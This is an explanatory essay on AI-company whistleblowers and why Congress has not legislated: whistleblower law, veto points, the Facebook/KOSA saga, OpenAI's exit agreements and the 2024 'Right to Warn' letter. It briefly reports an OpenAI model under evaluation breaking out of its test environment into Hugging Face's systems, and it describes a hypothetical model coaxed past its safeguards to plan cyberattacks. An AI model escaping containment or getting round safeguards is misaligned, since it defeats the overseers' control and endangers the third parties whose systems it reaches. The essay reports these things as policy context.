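# Warnings from AI company insiders: whether the public believes them and why legislators may not act

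## What whistleblowing is and the steps from a warning to a law

Whistleblowing is when current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people who may be able to do something about them. Most researchers still use this definition, which comes from *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985). Near and Miceli had nuclear plants and defence contractors in mind. Since 2023, people have also used the term for employees of AI companies who tell the public and lawmakers that their employers' product is dangerous, in some cases dangerous enough to end human life.

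Most of these people worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, or Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. In September 2026, one resignation from Anthropic dominated the debate about AI in the US Congress. Yet the main federal bill to protect them, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending that November, about eighteen months after its introduction, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Explaining why such a widely heard warning left the law unchanged requires looking at both whether people believed it and how legislatures work.

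### Warnings and disclosures

An *insider* is a current or former employee, contractor or board member of an AI company. A *warning* is any statement, public or private, that something is dangerous, and it may contain no new facts. A *disclosure* passes on specific non-public facts or documents about an organisation's conduct. It becomes a *protected disclosure* when the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Such punishment is called *retaliation* and can be dismissal, demotion, a legal threat or something less formal. *Whistleblowing 101*, from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises members on whistleblowers, also counts ostracism by colleagues and smear campaigns that shut a person out of a career.

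Three invented people show why the distinctions matter.

If an engineer sends a newspaper the result of an internal safety test showing that a new model will help a user plan an attack on a power grid, the engineer has made a disclosure. Whether the law protects that disclosure depends on what the result proves, where the engineer works and who received it. The law would be more likely to protect it if the engineer had sent the same document to a government agency.

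A researcher resigns and writes that she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five. She has given a warning but disclosed no company information, because the number is her own judgement. A ban on dismissing her would not help, because she has already left. Her old contracts may still bind her. A non-disclosure agreement forbids her to reveal confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company, even using facts that everyone knows. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, made a similar distinction between argument and information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defined a "risk-related concern" as an argument that a system causes or could cause harm, and confidential information as anything non-public about the company.

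A chief executive tells a Senate committee that AI could kill a great many people and asks for regulation. He is an insider and he has given a warning. He is no whistleblower on Near and Miceli's account, because a whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and he could stop it on Monday. Listeners may fairly ask why he doesn't, or whether the rules he wants would weigh more on his rivals. (His usual answer, that a company which stops alone only hands the lead to someone less careful, may be true. It is still an answer the engineer and the researcher never have to give.)

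### Dangerous but legal

American whistleblower law developed sector by sector. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, lists technology as an industry without a federal whistleblower statute of its own. Tech workers can sometimes use laws on workplace safety or securities fraud, if the facts fit. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, has a general whistleblower statute that protects private employees, but only when they report a violation of law.

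In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas nobody yet regulated many of the risks that worried them.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) work through a hypothetical case. A company trains a record-breaking model. A routine internal evaluation shows that, with some coaxing past its safeguards, the model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but before one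 it is very uncertain whether the company has broken the law. An employee who lost her job for telling a government agency in confidence might therefore have no legal claim.

Something similar happened later, in July 2026, when an OpenAI model under evaluation broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) concluded that if an employee had seen the risk beforehand and reported it to the government, her protection would have been unclear.

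US law has a test for danger that is separate from illegality. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most federal employees but no private ones, protects a person who reasonably believes that a disclosure shows "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The Congressional Research Service explained in *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) that the authorities applying the test consider the likelihood and timing of the harm when judging whether the danger is specific, and the severity of the harm when judging whether it is substantial. The Act does not protect general philosophical or policy disagreements.

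The resigning researcher's forecast, a one-in-five chance that everyone dies, describes a danger that is substantial under that test but hardly specific, because it doesn't say when or how. The engineer's test result fits the legal test much better, although the harm in it is smaller. So even a law that went beyond illegal conduct would cover some AI warnings and miss the ones that get the most attention. Bullock and Arnold said the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which borrows the federal test, would probably not cover fears of highly speculative harm or leaks to the press.

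Two arguments support these limits. A company has a legitimate interest in its trade secrets, and Bullock and Arnold warned that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee take them to a competitor. An employer would also find it hard to run a project if everyone on it who thought it unwise were protected from dismissal.

Some private employees already have more protection. Railroad workers may report a hazardous condition even if it breaks no rule, and Illinois protects good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed out in their response to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*. Sayidali and colleagues cite New York as another example. California has had a law specifically for AI whistleblowers since the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose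 Problems as Technology Grows*.

### Noticing, speaking and reaching a legislator

Protection from retaliation matters at one of the steps between a warning and a law. An insider has to notice a danger, speak about it, reach a legislator, and be believed. The issue then has to get onto the agenda, and a bill has to pass every *veto point*, meaning every stage at which one person or group can stop it. Real cases may skip steps or take them out of order, but a warning can fail at any of them.

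Problems with an AI model can be hard to notice. Often only the people who built it can see what is wrong, and what they see may be ambiguous. If nobody runs a test, nobody sees the problem it might have revealed. In Near and Miceli's model of whistleblowing, an observer must first decide that the activity is actually wrongful, and is more likely to do so when the evidence is clear and the conduct conflicts with the organisation's own stated values.

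Most people who see wrongdoing at work say nothing. When Congress debated the Whistleblower Protection Act, Senator Carl Levin cited surveys from 1980 and 1983 in which 70 percent of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. The share who kept quiet for fear of reprisal rose from 20 percent in 1980 to 37 percent in 1983. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) analysed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that employees who saw wrongdoing were more likely to report it when it was serious and the evidence was convincing.

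Whether people report wrongdoing also depends on whether they expect it to achieve something. In a survey of federal employees that Near and Miceli report, about 80 percent named the prospect of getting something done as one of the two things that would most move them to report, and about 40 percent named protection from retaliation. These are old figures from government offices, and an AI researcher with valuable shares and plenty of other job offers may weigh things differently. If the figures carry over roughly, an anti-retaliation law addresses the motive fewer employees named, and a legislature that never acts on warnings discourages other insiders from coming forward.

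*Internal Reporting*, by Ethical Systems, reports that the great majority of employees who raise a concern first tell someone within the organisation, then go to the press or an agency if they are punished or nothing happens. Legislators never hear about concerns that the company resolves or successfully suppresses. A concern that does go outside the company may be stopped by a non-disclosure agreement, or may reach a congressional office that doesn't know how to handle it. The House advisory office has a staff of four and does not itself receive or investigate disclosures. In 2025 it gave 258 consultations on individual whistleblower cases to 136 offices, about five a week across all subjects, according to its *2025 Annual Report* by Devine, Jones and colleagues.

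### Belief, and three meanings of "public trust"

The 2024 letter ran into trouble at the next step. Platformer, in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, noted that the main newspaper story about the letter contained only one specific complaint from its organiser, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer, a technology newsletter sympathetic to people who warn early, expected readers to interpret the letter according to what they already thought of the AI safety movement. The signatories said their contracts forbade them to give more detail. That may well be true, and it leaves insiders in a difficult position, because they risk a lawsuit if they reveal the details that would persuade a doubter.

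Commentators often treat belief in such warnings as a matter of "public trust", a phrase that covers at least three things.

- Fear of AI is the expectation that the technology will do harm. A person can have it without ever having heard of a whistleblower.
- Trust in AI companies is confidence that they will act responsibly and tell the truth.
- Belief in a particular warning is the judgement that this person, making this claim, is right.

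None of the three determines the others. Someone may fear AI because it threatens her job and still think that talk of extinction is nonsense. Distrust of the companies may lead a listener to believe a researcher who quit, or to suspect that she is advertising how powerful her former employer's product is. A poll that finds widespread fear is therefore weak evidence that the public believes insiders.

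### The agenda

A legislator may fully believe a warning and still put other issues first. The issue's *salience* then matters, meaning how much it weighs with people when they vote or act, as opposed to what they answer when a pollster brings it up. There are signs that AI's salience rose in 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the wording combines AI with data centres, the figure doesn't separate voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of losing control of machines.

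Events can move legislators more than arguments do. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own agent was responsible. The *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release the same day as OpenAI's announcement, and that two House members introduced another two days later, on the ability to shut down the most powerful systems. Warner is unlikely to have drafted his bill in a day, so the accident probably gave legislators an opening to propose ideas that already existed.

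Introducing a bill is easy, however, and gatekeepers control what gets onto a crowded agenda. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarised reporting that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a proposed select panel on AI after the November elections to protect their jurisdictions.

### Veto points in Congress

A federal bill must pass the House and the Senate in the same words and then get the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Before that, it goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing or a vote. Most bills get neither. Senator Chuck Grassley sponsors the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) and chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill was sent to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions when it was introduced. Its supporters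 had to write to a different chairman, as the Senate Judiciary Committee described in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

A bill that leaves committee needs time on the floor, which the majority's leaders control in both chambers. In the House, a simple majority can then pass it. In the Senate, debate on most bills can continue until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, so 41 can block a bill that 59 support. A bill can pass the House easily and still fail in the Senate. In 2026, a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity passed the House 417 to 3 and then failed a procedural vote in the Senate, as KUNC reported in *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*. Senate Democrats objected that it only asked states to consider the idea. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, but they will have 56 seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate, and will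 face a Republican president.

*Unanimous consent* avoids the wait. A senator asks the chamber to pass a bill at once, without a recorded vote, and it passes unless someone objects. A single objection returns the bill to the slow route, which can amount to defeat near the end of a session. Grassley tried this for his bill in late September 2026. Legislators can also avoid the wait by attaching a proposal to a bill that Congress will almost certainly pass. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

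The last obstacle is that a bill with safety rules may also contain provisions that legislators oppose, such as *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined safety duties for the largest developers with a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. AI safety advocates and labour groups were among its critics, according to the *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). By November the Democrat, Lori Trahan, was reworking a related bill so that it would displace only the weaker state laws, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on. A legislator who wants federal safety rules can still vote against a bill that contains them if it would displace a stricter law in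 the legislator's own state.

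## The Facebook disclosures of 2021 and the federal law that did not follow

The Facebook disclosures of 2021 came shortly before AI insiders began to go public. They are the clearest example of how a warning can get through almost every step toward a federal law and still fail at the last one.

Frances Haugen worked on misinformation as a product manager at Facebook. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research, slides and staff discussions. The non-profit Whistleblower Aid provided her lawyers. The Wall Street Journal began a series based on her documents that September, and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. On 5 October she testified before a Senate subcommittee, whose Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and senior Republican, Marsha Blackburn, both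 supported her.

Much of what the documents described was not clearly illegal, and AI insiders later objected to the same gap in the law. The complaints were therefore based on the claim that Facebook had misled its investors, because its public statements about safety didn't match its own research.

### What the documents showed

Some of the documents described a programme that exempted celebrities and politicians from the ordinary rules. Others described a change to the news feed that staff thought rewarded anger. The documents about teenage girls on Instagram, which Facebook owns, moved Congress most. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In another study, among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of those in Britain and 6 percent of those in America traced them to Instagram.

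Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, replied that the press had misread these figures. The "one in three" referred only to girls who already had body image problems. The suicide figures came from a subgroup and amounted to about 1 percent of all the teenagers surveyed. For 11 of the 12 problems in one study, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. Some of the research had only 40 participants. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, denied that the company put profit before safety and asked why a company that didn't care would study the problem. The company pointed out that Haugen had spent less than two years there and had not worked on the research about teenagers.

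The complaint about subgroups was correct, although 1 percent of Instagram's teenage users would still be many people. A more serious weakness is that the surveys relied on teenagers to diagnose the cause of their own unhappiness, so they can't show what would have happened to the same teenagers without Instagram. Laurence Steinberg, a psychologist who studies adolescence, made this point in the New York Times within days of the hearing. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the wider literature and did not find that it supported the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population.

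Haugen's lack of seniority matters much less, because she was asking people to rely on Facebook's own documents, not on her judgement of teenage psychology. The documents are good evidence that Facebook's researchers had found signs of harm and reported them internally while the public heard something more reassuring, but they are weak evidence of how much harm Instagram does. Facebook held most of the data that might have shown this, and outside researchers could not get access to it.

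### Laws already under way in Britain and the European Union

Haugen testified to a committee of the British Parliament on 25 October 2021 and to a committee of the European Parliament two weeks later. Britain and the European Union now have laws that require large platforms to assess and reduce risks to children, but the dates don't support crediting her with them.

The British government had published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, and the committee that heard Haugen had already been set up to examine it. The committee drew on her evidence in its December 2021 report, and the bill became law in October 2023. The inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm online, also strongly influenced the debate. In the European Union, the Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the proposal already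 included the duty to assess risks and a right for vetted researchers to obtain platforms' data. The Act became law in October 2022.

Her documents probably made the British and EU laws harder to water down, since legislators could cite a platform's own research against it. But both laws would very likely exist without her. In 2021, Britain and the EU each had a bill that was already moving forward with the executive's backing, and the United States did not. The British bill also faced the free speech objection that later troubled the American bill. The government responded by dropping the duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults, while keeping the duties to protect children.

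### The Kids Online Safety Act, 2022 to 2024

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022, four months after the hearing. According to Connecticut Public's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), the bill would cover social media, online games, messaging and video streaming, and would let children and parents turn off features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and opt out of algorithmic recommendations.

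Most of the fight has been over another provision, the *duty of care*. A platform would have to "exercise reasonable care" in designing its features, in order to prevent or reduce a list of harms to minors. A platform that failed to do so could face legal action even if it broke no more specific rule. The current list of harms includes sexual exploitation, suicidal behaviour, eating disorders and compulsive use, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*.

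The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously in July 2022, but it got no floor vote. More than 90 civil society groups warned that platforms would respond by cutting LGBTQ teenagers off from information, and congressional leaders left the bill out of that year's final spending package. The sponsors reintroduced it in 2023 and rewrote parts of it, and some LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition.

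On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which had 72 cosponsors, by 91 votes to 3. The case for the bill relied partly on whistleblowers, including Haugen and Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had told senators in 2023 about unwanted sexual advances to young teenagers on Instagram. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), Blackburn said that the platforms had known about the harm and that senators had learned this from the companies' own whistleblowers.

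Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican and one of the three senators who voted no, had explained his objections in a speech five days earlier. The Congressional Record printed it under *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), the name of the unrelated bill that the Senate used as a vehicle for KOSA. Paul argued that the harm comes from what children see, since nobody would worry about an endless scroll of Shakespeare or algebra problems, and that a platform can therefore reduce it only by removing material. In his view, news about climate change and pictures of war make many teenagers anxious, and a platform that feared lawsuits might hide both, even from adults if treating minors separately cost too much. He cited opposition from Students for Life Action, an anti-abortion group, and the American Civil Liberties Union, each of which expected officials to use the law against its own side's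 speech.

Blumenthal compared the bill to rules on seatbelts and airbags, which regulate how a company designs a product. The comparison fits autoplay, because a rule against autoplay doesn't depend on what is playing. It fits recommendations less well. A system that sends dieting videos to a girl with anorexia does harm because of what is in the videos, and a company trying to meet the bill's duty of care would have to decide which videos are harmful. Paul's description of the bill's proposed council on children's online safety as "speech police" was less convincing, because the council would have given advice, while the Federal Trade Commission enforced the duty.

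Blackburn told the Senate on the day of the vote that the House leadership supported the bill, but it never reached the House floor. Speaker Mike Johnson said he agreed with its purpose but worried about its effect on free speech. In the last weeks of the session the sponsors won endorsements from technology executives including Elon Musk, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026), but the House leaders still did not bring it to a vote. The bill lapsed in January 2025, and the sponsors had to start again.

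### Researchers on virtual reality, 2025

By then Facebook had renamed itself Meta and was selling virtual reality headsets. In September 2025 two of its former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Blackburn chaired. They belonged to a group of current and former employees who had given Congress internal documents, again with the help of Whistleblower Aid.

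The group alleged that after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers began screening research on sensitive subjects and edited or blocked some studies of young people in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his superiors then ordered the recording and written notes destroyed. Savage said Meta knew that many children under 13 used its headsets but avoided confirming it, because it would then have had to remove them.

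Meta replied that its critics had stitched a few examples together into a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected about children under 13 without a parent's consent. The number of studies is a fair answer to any suggestion that Meta had stopped researching these issues, but neither that number nor the critics' examples show how many studies lawyers had altered.

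If the allegation is true, it weakens the hope that disclosures will make companies more open. Haugen could copy research because Facebook had done it and written it down. After such a leak, a company has a reason to write less down, which leaves the next insider with less to disclose.

The hearing gave the sponsors another argument for KOSA, which they had reintroduced that May. It did not get the bill passed.

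### Two bills and one objection, 2026

In June 2026 the bill became tied to AI policy. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing KOSA and other measures. A senator who wanted KOSA might now have to accept preemption to get it.

On 29 June the House passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, by 266 votes to 117. Its version of KOSA replaced the duty of care with a requirement that platforms adopt and enforce reasonable policies and procedures against the listed harms. Supporters of the package said the original duty threatened free speech. Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that House Republicans had weakened the bill under pressure from big technology companies, according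 to *Democratic Senators Oppose 'Weak' House Kids Online Safety Act* (Casper, 2026).

Snap, X and Microsoft backed the Senate bill. Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026) reported that NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Snap and Meta, lobbied against that bill and even the weaker House version. At least one company, Snap, therefore endorsed a bill that its own trade association opposed.

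The Senate Commerce Committee approved the stronger version without dissent on 5 August. Blackburn told colleagues that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). On 30 September, hours before the Senate left for the election campaign, Blumenthal asked for unanimous consent to pass the bill, and Paul objected.

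*Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes Paul's objection with approval. The objection repeats the opening of his 2024 speech almost word for word, although the sponsors had since narrowed the duty. The earlier debate was about anxiety in general, but the new text covers certain diagnosable anxiety and depressive disorders linked to compulsive use. This partly answers his complaint about vagueness, but not his claim that platforms would remove lawful speech to be safe. Other critics worry more about privacy. The bill states that it does not require age checks, but the Congressional Research Service found that some platforms might introduce them anyway to work out which users the rules protect.

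KOSA had 75 cosponsors, 15 more than it takes to end debate, so Paul alone could not have stopped it in an ordinary vote. But the Republican leaders had not given it the floor time that such a vote needed. Biometric Update's *US Senate panel advances online child safety bill* reported that Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman, was confident that it would pass. Even if the Senate had passed the bill, the House would have had to accept a duty that it had just taken out.

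### What the states obtained

State attorneys general acted without waiting for Congress. In November 2021 a group of them opened an investigation into Instagram, citing the reports about its internal research, and in 2023 dozens of states sued Meta. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement of up to about $17 billion that would also restrict how minors use its platforms and give parents more controls. A court still has to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*.

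This settlement is probably the largest result that can be traced, at least in part, to Haugen. It came through existing consumer protection and privacy laws and binds only one company. Tammy Rodriguez, a Connecticut mother who sued Meta and Snap after her 11-year-old daughter's suicide, welcomed the settlement but said she still wanted a statute that applied to all the companies. On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general asked Congress for such a statute and endorsed the Senate version of KOSA, which would let states pass stronger laws.

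At the end of November 2026, KOSA had still not had a floor vote in this Congress. Blumenthal hoped to attach it to another measure. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill already included a different proposal, which would make it easier for victims of online child sexual exploitation to sue platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). If KOSA is not law by 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again in committee, and without Blackburn, who will be governor of Tennessee. Blumenthal expects better terms once Democrats control both chambers.

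In the five years since Haugen testified, both chambers have voted for some version of the bill by large margins, but never the same version in the same Congress. Her documents helped persuade members of both parties that there was a problem, but could not settle what a platform should be liable for, and the two chambers still disagree about that.

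## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 letter on a right to warn

Haugen brought thousands of pages of documents to Congress, but the people who warned about advanced AI in 2023 offered hardly any. Some of them ran the companies they were warning about.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, left Google at the start of May 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he said had acted responsibly. On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear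 war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories who worked in AI, and Fortune (2023) reported that Altman was one of them.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI between September and December. At the first, he asked the attendees, who included most of the leading technology executives, whether government should play a part in regulating AI. Everyone raised a hand, but this didn't commit them to any particular rule. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research. It left committees to draft the laws, and Congress passed no safety statute.

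In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details. About 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding his return, and he was back within days. An investigation concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

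### How the exit papers worked

By mid-May 2024 Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI, including two reportedly fired for alleged leaks. Most of the others said little. When someone on an internet forum asked William Saunders why he had resigned, he answered "no comment". Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, was an exception. On 17 May he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing resources. The same day, the company confirmed that it was closing the team and moving the work elsewhere in the company.

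Also on 17 May, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper offered an explanation for the silence. She had seen the papers OpenAI gave to people who left.

The exit agreements worked because OpenAI employees often received most of their pay as equity, in the form of units in the company. A unit *vests* once the employee has worked long enough to own it, and people in Silicon Valley generally regard vested equity as money already earned. But OpenAI was a private company, so employees could not sell their units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for the company to organise a sale, known as a tender offer.

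Departing OpenAI employees received a separation letter with a general release, which is a promise not to bring legal claims. They had 60 days to sign or lose their vested equity, which they already owned. The release came with a lifelong non-disparagement clause and a term that made it a breach to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage from Piper's report that Willison reproduced.

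Piper published many of the documents five days later. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for an extra week, OpenAI replied that it required the signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI replied by email that not signing "could impact your equity". After one former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped saying it might cancel his units and instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own the units but might never be able to sell them.

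The incorporation papers of the entity that held the equity backed up these threats. They allowed OpenAI to cancel the units of a former employee who did not sign a release, to reduce a dismissed employee's units to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and to choose who could sell. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed such a document on 10 April 2023. It also quoted a California employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

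The ban on mentioning the agreement probably misled outsiders more than the ban on criticism did. People who know that a company's former employees are barred from criticising it can discount their silence. Until May 2024 almost nobody outside OpenAI knew about its restrictions, so a former researcher who said nothing or posted a warm farewell seemed to have no complaints.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo refused

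Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that it "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people). He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo said it made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing the equity would have left the family with roughly $350,000.

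Giving up that money gained him only limited freedom to speak. He could now say in public that he distrusted OpenAI's leaders, but the confidentiality duties from his time as an employee still applied, so he could not freely describe the internal events that had made him distrust them. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, since few people give up most of their savings for a view they don't hold, but it is much weaker evidence that he was right.

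Most former OpenAI employees gave in to the pressure, according to Piper's second report, which *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes at length. The public learned about the terms of the exit agreements because a few former employees did not give in.

### OpenAI's response

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

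The documents Piper published on 22 May made Altman's account harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and Altman's signature was on the incorporation papers. Altman may still have been telling the truth, since people can sign a long corporate document without reading every clause. In that case, the chief executive of a company that asked the public to trust its care had unknowingly approved the power to take millions of dollars from people who criticised it. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit terms and how far he was involved (Fortune, 2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and the court has not tested his claim.

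Altman and other executives answered staff questions about the contract at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, wording that covered Kokotajlo. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", NBC Los Angeles reported. OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

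Quartz quoted OpenAI as releasing former employees from their nondisparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as a release for a majority of former staff. People usually get a mutual clause by negotiating for one, so the exception may have kept some of the most senior people who left quiet. On tender offers, OpenAI said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

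### The four principles

Twelve days after that memo, on 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to commit to four principles.

1. A company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risk-related concerns, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with a vested economic benefit. This would rule out the threat about tender offers as well as outright cancellation.
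2. It would set up a process through which current and former employees could raise concerns anonymously, in a way they could verify, with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise.
3. It would support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public too, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property were "appropriately protected".
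4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees would have to use it first. Until then they would stay free to go to the public.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic. Hinton endorsed the letter, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) described as prominent computer scientists known for foundational work in machine learning.

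The fourth principle drew the sharpest criticism. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he agreed with the spirit of the letter, but that it would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit, and that releasing a lab's confidential information could itself be dangerous. A criminal could, for example, copy the method from a full account of how a model got past its safeguards. The employee would also have to judge whether a concern was risk-related, whether the company's process was adequate and whether it had failed, and she might be wrong about any of these.

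The trade-secret proviso weakens the third principle because a company can plausibly treat nearly everything about an unreleased model as a trade secret, including its test results. If the company's lawyers decide what "appropriately protected" means, employees can say that they are worried but little else. The fourth principle has no such proviso, though it accepts that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

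Disclosure to the press is the hardest case. A regulator can keep a secret, investigate and conclude that the employee was mistaken, while a newspaper story can't be withdrawn. That is a good reason to prefer regulators where there are any with the power to act, and in June 2024 no US agency had general responsibility for the safety of AI models. The signatories had also just seen what the press could do. OpenAI's exit terms had stood for about five years, and the company dropped most of them six days after Vox described them. (Publishing a contract gives nobody a dangerous capability, so this example supports leaks about a company's conduct better than leaks about its models.)

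The fourth principle makes more sense as a bargaining position. A company could keep its employees from going to the public by building a channel they trusted. OpenAI did not accept the offer in those terms. It said it agreed that rigorous debate was needed, and it already had an anonymous hotline. VentureBeat noted that a week before the letter, OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members. The signatories had already said that such corporate governance structures would not be enough, because the company's financial incentives worked against oversight.

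### The complaint to the SEC and Senator Grassley's inquiry

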